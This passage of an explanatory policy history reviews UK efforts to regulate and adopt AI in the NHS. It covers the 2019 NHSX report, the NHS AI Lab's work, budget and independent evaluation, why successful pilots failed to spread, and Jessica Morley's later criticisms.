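2. People often misinterpreted the rules, especially those on data.
3. In a few cases the rules did not work. Following them to the letter would have been so cumbersome that regulators followed their spirit instead.
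4. Some regulators' responsibilities were unclear or overlapped, so nobody enforced certain requirements. In particular, no regulator directly oversaw the quality of the data used to train algorithms.
5. Regulators were unsure how to handle some aspects of AI, such as adaptive algorithms.

Harwich and Martinez concluded from the fourth problem that nobody was responsible for preventing bias in algorithms, which may be a slight overstatement. A company seeking CE marking had to provide clinical evidence, which could reveal bias if the study included enough patients from different groups. But this check would come only after the company had built the product, and half of developers did not plan to seek CE marking.

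They saw few faults in the regulations and called the MHRA's guidance on CE marking clear. This seems to conflict with the survey chapter, where Morley and her co-writers complained that developers could not tell whether algorithms counted as medical devices. Both claims may be right if the guidance explained well how to get CE marking but less well who needed it.

Getting data was the most confusing stage. Developers struggled to work out their legal basis for using it and whether their project counted as research. Several projects were meant to help with this and other problems. NICE was building HealthTech Connect, a free database where companies could describe a product once for several public bodies. The Care Quality Commission was running a regulatory sandbox, working with companies on how to inspect services that use machine learning.

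Some of the problems remained in July 2020, when regulators, NHS leaders and developers met at a workshop described in *Realising Smart Regulation in Healthcare* (Harwich and Martinez, 2020). Developers still could not learn how good a dataset was before they got access to it, which made it harder to spot bias early. Participants suggested that the organisations holding data should publish how they collected it and its limits. There was also still no harmonised standard for validating algorithms.

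In 2026 a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare heard similar complaints. It received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In a statement on the Commission's recommendations, the Health Research Authority (HRA (2026)) said it had asked for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research. Harwich and Martinez had described confusion on this point seven years earlier. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

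### Proposals on data, adoption, skills and standards

Apart from the NHS AI Lab, the 2019 report's proposals fell into five areas.

Developers were to ask first whether they needed confidential patient records, or whether they might instead use anonymous data or synthetic data, which resemble real records but do not describe real people. If they did need confidential records, they should assess the privacy risks at the concept stage. Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, was meanwhile setting up specialist data hubs and an online gateway where researchers could find datasets.

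The advice on adoption came from the RSA, a charity that researches social policy. In June and July 2019 it interviewed 12 professionals who developed, bought or used data-driven technology. The interviewees thought adoption depended on evidence, support from leading clinicians and acceptance by patients. The RSA recommended a rigorous test for bias, more pilots, and starting with administrative tools to prove the benefits of AI. Twelve interviews is a small sample, and the RSA did not report interviewing any patients, although patients' acceptance was one of its main factors in adoption.

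CogStack, software developed by King's College Hospital and its partners, is one such administrative tool. In a test at a fracture clinic, it raised the share of cases with accurately recorded procedures from about 10% to 30% within a month. The developers valued this at £1.26 million of financial activity a year. That probably means payments the hospital could claim for work it had already done, rather than a saving for the NHS as a whole.

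Researchers including Sarah Deeny and Adam Steventon wrote the proposals on measuring impact. They wanted the NHS to model a product's likely effects before adopting it, as it does for vaccines and screening programmes. The same image-reading algorithm, for instance, would have different effects in a community clinic, where it decides who sees a specialist, and in a hospital, where it assists the specialist. After adoption, they wanted analysts to compare patients whose care involved the product with similar patients who received the usual care. This would sometimes require data from the company, so they recommended that hospitals agree on data sharing at the start.

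The chapter on skills called for NHS analysts who understand the strengths and weaknesses of AI, can design studies that others can repeat, and know how to document their data. It also recommended small technical teams to build and test prototypes quickly. Staff at every level would need enough judgement to tell whether AI would help with a given problem.

NHSX also wanted common international standards, and surveyed fellow members of the Global Digital Health Partnership, a group of governments and health agencies. Only 44% of members had a national or regional policy framework for AI, although 62% of the AI products they cited as examples were already in use. More than 81% said their regulator did not yet cover adaptive algorithms in clinical settings. The number of members who answered is missing, but the percentages would fit as few as 16.

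Better reporting of research was the most clearly justified of the international proposals. The chapter cites a 2019 review by Liu and colleagues that started with more than 20,000 studies of AI diagnosis. Only 82 compared the algorithm with health professionals, and only 14 of those tested both on the same outside data. Many studies left out basic details, such as who the patients were or how much data was missing. NHSX backed work on new reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI, which an international group had announced in September 2019.

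## How did this work feed into the NHS AI Lab, and what came of it?

The 2019 report also proposed what the NHS AI Lab should do. The government had already promised to fund the Lab, so the report could shape its work but not the decision to create it. The Lab ran until 2024 on a little over half of the £250 million that Hancock had announced. It spent most of the money on developing and testing AI products, some of which did well, but it struggled to spread them across the NHS. Morley left NHSX in January 2020, before most of this work began.

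### How the Lab began

Hancock announced the Lab on 8 August 2019, almost 12 weeks before NHSX published the report. NHSX had proposed it with the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a partnership that helps new treatments and devices reach NHS patients. In a blog post that day, NHSX (2019) said that most AI in health care had worked only on a small scale and under tight constraints, and that the Lab would help more patients benefit sooner.

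In this post, NHSX cited a summary that Morley and Joshi had published the week before, and called them its "AI leads". It also said that any company working with the NHS through the Lab would have to comply with the Code, which was otherwise voluntary. The State of the Nation survey had closed in June, so NHSX had its results too.

But none of this shows how much the policy work influenced the decision to fund the Lab. The post does not identify who drafted the proposal, and it ends with the Twitter handles of Sam Roberts and Tara Donnelly, not those of Morley and Joshi. Hancock may have needed little persuading. In *Health Secretary announces £250 million investment in artificial intelligence* (2019), he said the country was "on the cusp of a huge health tech revolution".

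When the report came out in October, NHSX wrote in *The NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab* that the research behind the report showed the Lab would be "essential". NHSX was not an independent judge, since it had proposed the Lab and was going to host it. The August announcement had already included three of the six functions the report gave the Lab: training staff, inspecting algorithms and making the NHS run more efficiently. The report's more distinctive ideas were research on tools that help people apply ethics and regulation, and environments for testing products.

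### Early advice on ethics and public involvement

On 30 August, Morley published advice to the Lab in her paper with Floridi. They welcomed the investment but feared a repeat of care.data, a failed scheme to collect GP records in a central database. They also made the case for soft ethics that the 2019 report later repeated, comparing regulations to the rules of a game, which do not tell players how to win.

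Their main argument was that AI can do harm at five levels, and that policymakers were looking only at the first. They used the example of triage software, which advises patients on whether to stay at home, see a GP or go to hospital:

- **Individual:** If developers trained the software mostly on men, it may miss a heart attack in a woman whose symptoms are nausea and back pain.
- **Interpersonal:** A patient may trust the software over a doctor who disagrees with it.
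- **Group:** The software may be less accurate for ethnic groups that are underrepresented in the data, leaving them in worse health.
- **Institutional:** A hospital may be unable to put a problem right if the companies that handled the data do not have to disclose how they collected or processed it.
- **Societal:** Officials may use the software's data to decide where to send resources. People in areas that lose out would have no way to audit the algorithm and prove it.

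Morley and Floridi included the Code in this criticism, although Morley had led the work on it. They wrote that it asked developers to think about their specific user but gave NHS buyers no guidance on how an algorithm might affect whole groups. Two months later, NHSX published guidance on Principle 7 that partly addressed this, because its stakeholder analysis covers everyone a product affects. But NHSX wrote it for developers, not buyers.

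Morley and Floridi recommended an Ethics Advisory Board that would include patients, clinicians, ethicists, developers and regulators. NHSX had already planned a "network of experts" with a similar membership to oversee the Lab, so the new element was a body devoted to ethics. They did not say whether the board should be able to stop a project, which would have determined how much influence it had.

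Two weeks later, Steventon, Deeny and two other analysts at the Health Foundation, a charity, published an editorial in the BMJ, *New AI laboratory for the NHS*. They wrote that the public should help shape decisions about how the NHS uses data and protects privacy, and warned that some people would not accept any commercial access to data. They also wanted developers to work with underserved communities, and the NHS to test products in real settings and invest in its roughly 10,000 data analysts.

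Steventon and colleagues said the Lab needed a clear national strategy behind it. Almost five years later, the Health Foundation's *Priorities for an AI in health care strategy* (2024) still found no overarching strategy.

### What the Lab did with its six functions

The table sets the functions proposed in October 2019 beside the main work that followed.

| Proposed function | Work that followed |
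|---|---|
| Speed up the adoption of proven AI | AI in Health and Care Award, especially its later phases |
| Encourage AI for operational efficiency | Some projects within the Award |
| Create environments for testing | National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database; attempts at shared platforms |
| Train the workforce | Learning resources for NHS staff and developers |
| Inspect algorithms | Independent evaluations of 13 products in the Award |
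| Fund research on applying ethics and regulation | AI Ethics Initiative; AI Regulation programme |

The Award put £113 million, about four-fifths of the Lab's budget at the time, into 83 projects, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues counted 86 projects in *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence* (2026). The Award had four phases, from feasibility studies to use at several hospitals.

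Operational efficiency got less attention than the 2019 report had suggested. According to Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise*, the University of Edinburgh researchers who evaluated the Lab wrote that many projects were in popular areas like diagnostics and did not always address wider needs such as resource planning. The market was already concentrated on diagnosis in 2019, and a competition led by suppliers was unlikely to change that.

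The Lab's work on shared data had mixed results. Digital Health News reported that by early 2021 its Covid-19 database held more than 40,000 scans and X-rays from over 10,000 patients at 18 NHS trusts, and that hospitals and universities were using the images to study the disease. But the Lab ran into technical and legal problems when it tried to build shared infrastructure for several trusts, according to Mozaffar and colleagues.

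The Lab's work on regulation filled one of the gaps from 2019. The Lab supported adapting NICE's evidence standards framework to AI, and in August 2022 NICE extended the framework to adaptive algorithms, which the original version had left out.

There is less evidence on training. The NHS AI Lab put its guide, *A guide to good practice for digital and data-driven health technologies*, on the NHS Learning Hub with other learning resources, but a list of these resources does not show how many staff used them or what they learned.

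### Did anyone inspect algorithms already in use?

In August 2019 the government said the Lab would inspect algorithms "already used by the NHS" to make them safer, fairer and more robust. It seems to have come closest to this with the evaluations described in NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations*. Independent teams examined 13 products from the Award's final phase on eight subjects, including safety, accuracy, value and how well they fit the hospitals using them.

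Some teams found that accuracy differed from the company's figures. NHS England does not give the size or direction of the differences, but they are a good reason not to rely on suppliers' results alone.

Hospitals had installed some of these products before the Award, so the evaluators examined at least a few algorithms already in use. However, the companies had applied for funding and agreed to an evaluation. Published accounts of the Lab do not describe a general inspection, which would also have covered products whose makers had not volunteered. The Lab therefore probably kept this promise only in part.

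The evaluations had other limits. Only two of the 13 teams planned randomised trials. The others compared results before and after a hospital started using the product, sometimes with a similar hospital as a control. That design let companies update their software during the study but made it harder to rule out other causes of any improvement. Companies had also settled their plans before the evaluators arrived, which sometimes restricted the choice of hospitals or the time for collecting data.

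Teams did not consistently check whether results differed between groups of patients, although Morley and Floridi had warned about that kind of harm. Involving patients was difficult too, because they might not know that an algorithm had read their scans. One team turned to patient groups with experience of digital projects.

Some of the confusion described in the 2019 report persisted. People on the projects disagreed about whether administrative tools counted as medical devices. Some evaluators thought their work did not need approval as research, but then could not get data without proof of Health Research Authority approval.

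### The guide that replaced the Code

On 6 January 2021, DHSC published *A Guide to Good Practice for Digital and Data-Driven Health Technologies*, which the Lab had led. It replaced the Code's ten principles with twelve. As summarised by the law firm Covington, they ask suppliers to:

1. operate ethically
2. have a clear value proposition
3. make the product usable and accessible
4. test it and plan its future management
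5. ensure clinical safety
6. protect data
7. be transparent about data
8. ensure cybersecurity
9. meet regulatory requirements
10. use open standards and work with other systems
11. generate evidence of benefit
12. define the commercial strategy

Ethics, usability, technical assurance, clinical safety and regulation all gained their own principles. The Code's Principle 7, on explaining algorithms, was no longer a separate principle. Its requirement for an ethical examination became an instruction to follow the government's Data Ethics Framework, and testing moved to technical assurance. Suppliers still had to disclose whether an algorithm had only learned from training data and was not yet in clinical use, now under data transparency. The new arrangement is easier to follow for products without AI, but it gives less prominence to what was new in the Code.

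The guide's purpose also changed. DHSC described it as an account of what the NHS looks for when it buys technology, and Joshi said it would speed up adoption. This fits her and Morley's 2019 argument for ethics as a competitive advantage. But hospitals still had to check what they bought, and Mozaffar and colleagues later found that many lacked the staff and skills to assess AI products.

The Code has not been the current guidance since January 2021. The status of the 2021 guide in 2026 is less clear. NICE's *Tools and resources* links the evidence standards framework to Principle 11 of the guide, but this does not show that the whole guide is up to date. Either way, suppliers must follow data protection and medical device law, and they can use NICE's updated framework to plan their evidence.

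The AI and Digital Regulations Service offers NHS buyers the kind of help that Morley and Floridi had found missing from the Code, though not specifically on harm to groups. NHS England's *Understanding if digital technologies or AI are the right solution*, part of that service, advises buyers to start with the problem and consider whether something simpler than AI would solve it.

### How much money the Lab received

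Published totals for the Lab's budget differ:

| Total | Source |
|---|---|
| £250 million | The government's announcement, August 2019 |
| £139 million | NHS England's figure from May 2024, reported by Digital Health News |
| £143.5 million | Arden & GEM, Computer Weekly, and Cresswell and Williams |
| £170 million | Usher Institute |

The government promised £250 million but cut it to £143.5 million after a spending review, according to Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab*. Arden & GEM, an NHS support organisation, handled the economics in the Edinburgh evaluation. The £170 million figure comes from *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, a summary by the Usher Institute, the Edinburgh institute that led the evaluation. That figure may be a budget from before the final cut.

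The best figure for the Lab's funding is probably £143.5 million, which is 57% of what Hancock had announced. Kathrin Cresswell, who led the evaluation, still used the £143.5 million figure in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (Cresswell and Williams, 2026).

### The Edinburgh evaluation

NHS England commissioned the evaluation in March 2024, and the university published it on 29 April 2025. The researchers reviewed 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and observed 12 meetings and workshops. Their interviewees included 22 NHS England staff, 15 academics and 14 suppliers, but patients do not appear as a separate group.

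The Lab's leaders commissioned the study and supplied the first list of people to interview. Mozaffar and colleagues, who worked on it, said they had added people through their own contacts and analysed the results independently. The timing was a more serious problem, because the study started in the Lab's last year. The plan in the Usher Institute's *Independent mixed-methods evaluation of the NHS AI Lab* was partly to help projects still under way, but Cresswell and Williams acknowledged that the study offered few chances to improve the programme while it was running.

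Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) reports that the researchers concluded the Lab had made "considerable progress" in supporting new products and in learning how to develop, introduce and evaluate them. They also found early evidence of financial returns. In the most striking example, a tool that helped clinicians make urgent treatment decisions cost £1.25 million and saved an estimated £44 million across 150,000 patients, or about £290 per patient.

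That estimate is for one mature product, and the economists chose products whose benefits they could estimate with confidence. It is therefore a poor guide to the average return on more than 80 projects, many of them at an early stage. The effect of AI can also be hard to separate from other changes. In one of the earlier evaluations, a tool for stroke care came with a platform that let radiologists view scans remotely, which could have sped up treatment without any AI.

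The researchers could not reliably measure the Lab's overall effect because nobody had collected good baseline data at the start. In 2019 Deeny, Steventon and others had recommended planning for this kind of measurement before adopting a product.

### Why successful pilots did not spread

Mozaffar and colleagues identified 15 obstacles to wider use from the interviews and ten projects in the Award's last two phases. Many arose because there was no route from trial to purchase. The Award paid for a trial, but afterwards a company had to find hospitals willing to buy, and each might want its own evaluation. One supplier left its product in place for free when the trial ended because the hospitals had no commercial agreement to continue.

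Uncertainty about how to share the value of NHS data made this worse. DHSC had not decided whether it wanted shares, licence fees or lower prices from companies it had supported. The Code had similarly left the form of payment open in 2019. One supplier could not sell its product until it had signed an agreement with the NHS, and it expected that to take about two years.

Some products also solved the wrong problem. Mozaffar and colleagues mention a tool that contacted patients likely to miss appointments but did not change their behaviour. The 2019 report had given predicting missed appointments as an example of useful AI.

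Cresswell and Williams compared the Lab with two earlier NHS programmes, one that tried to give every hospital electronic records and another that paid advanced hospitals to become digital models for others. All three suffered from political deadlines, changes of minister and short-term budgets. Unlike the earlier programmes, the Lab had no central body to direct it, and Covid-19 disrupted its work further.

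The Lab also depended on infrastructure that many hospitals lacked, such as reliable Wi-Fi, working electronic records and good data. Cresswell and Williams recommend paying for these first, then helping hospitals learn from each other, and only then funding advanced products. This order seems sensible for tools that need data from several systems, but it is less convincing as a rule for every product, since they also found that many of the Lab's technologies could bring benefits faster than electronic records had.

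### Morley's later views

Morley has since made similar criticisms. By 2024 she was a researcher at Yale University's Digital Ethics Center. In *AI and the NHS*, Morley (2024) supported further investment but warned ministers not to treat AI as a "silver bullet". Patient data were still held in hundreds of separate databases, and very few AI systems had been through a clinical trial. She wanted policy to cover everything from the design of electronic records to monitoring products after sale.

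At a conference in March 2025, Morley also questioned what the NHS was using AI for, saying "We should focus on population goals not individual goals" (Digital Health News, *NHS ‘missing opportunity to leverage AI’ says Morley*, 2025). In her view, policies that promise to "empower" patients shift responsibility from the state to the individual. In a Digital Health News interview, *Morley*, she argued that telling people to be healthier amounts to blaming them if their surroundings make the advice too hard to follow. She would rather use AI, with the help of environmental data, to understand the social causes of illness.

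This falls well short of the hopes of 2019. The government promised "more personalised care" when it announced the Lab, and Hancock wanted a "predictive, preventive and personalised" service. He was not alone in this, as the Health Foundation counted 30 government policy documents between 2013 and 2023 that favoured personalised prevention.

Morley's position changed less than the contrast suggests. In August 2019 she and Floridi had already criticised policymakers for concentrating on individuals, but they were writing about the harms of AI and counted personalised medicine among its promising uses. By 2025 she was applying the same criticism to the benefits the NHS was seeking.

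Her argument is strongest for tools that give advice to people who cannot easily follow it, and applies less well to hospital care, where the evaluation's largest estimated saving came from a tool for treating individual patients. Morley said in the interview that the government was unlikely to change course until someone made a compelling economic case.

Another critique, *Beyond techno-optimism* (Morley, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the British Journal of General Practice and set out four limitations of the UK's policy on AI in health care. Morley is the first of its five authors, but the University of Dundee's record lists Sharifah Sekalala as the lead, so the paper cannot be read as Morley's views alone.

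Morley has also called for tighter regulation of ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and writes notes. She said that these tools had recorded tests that never took place, which could delay a diagnosis, and that most should count as medical devices. NHS England has since announced a £10 billion expansion of AI over three years, about 70 times the Lab's final budget. Much of the expected benefit depends on ambient voice tools and a triage tool in the NHS app, according to BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*.
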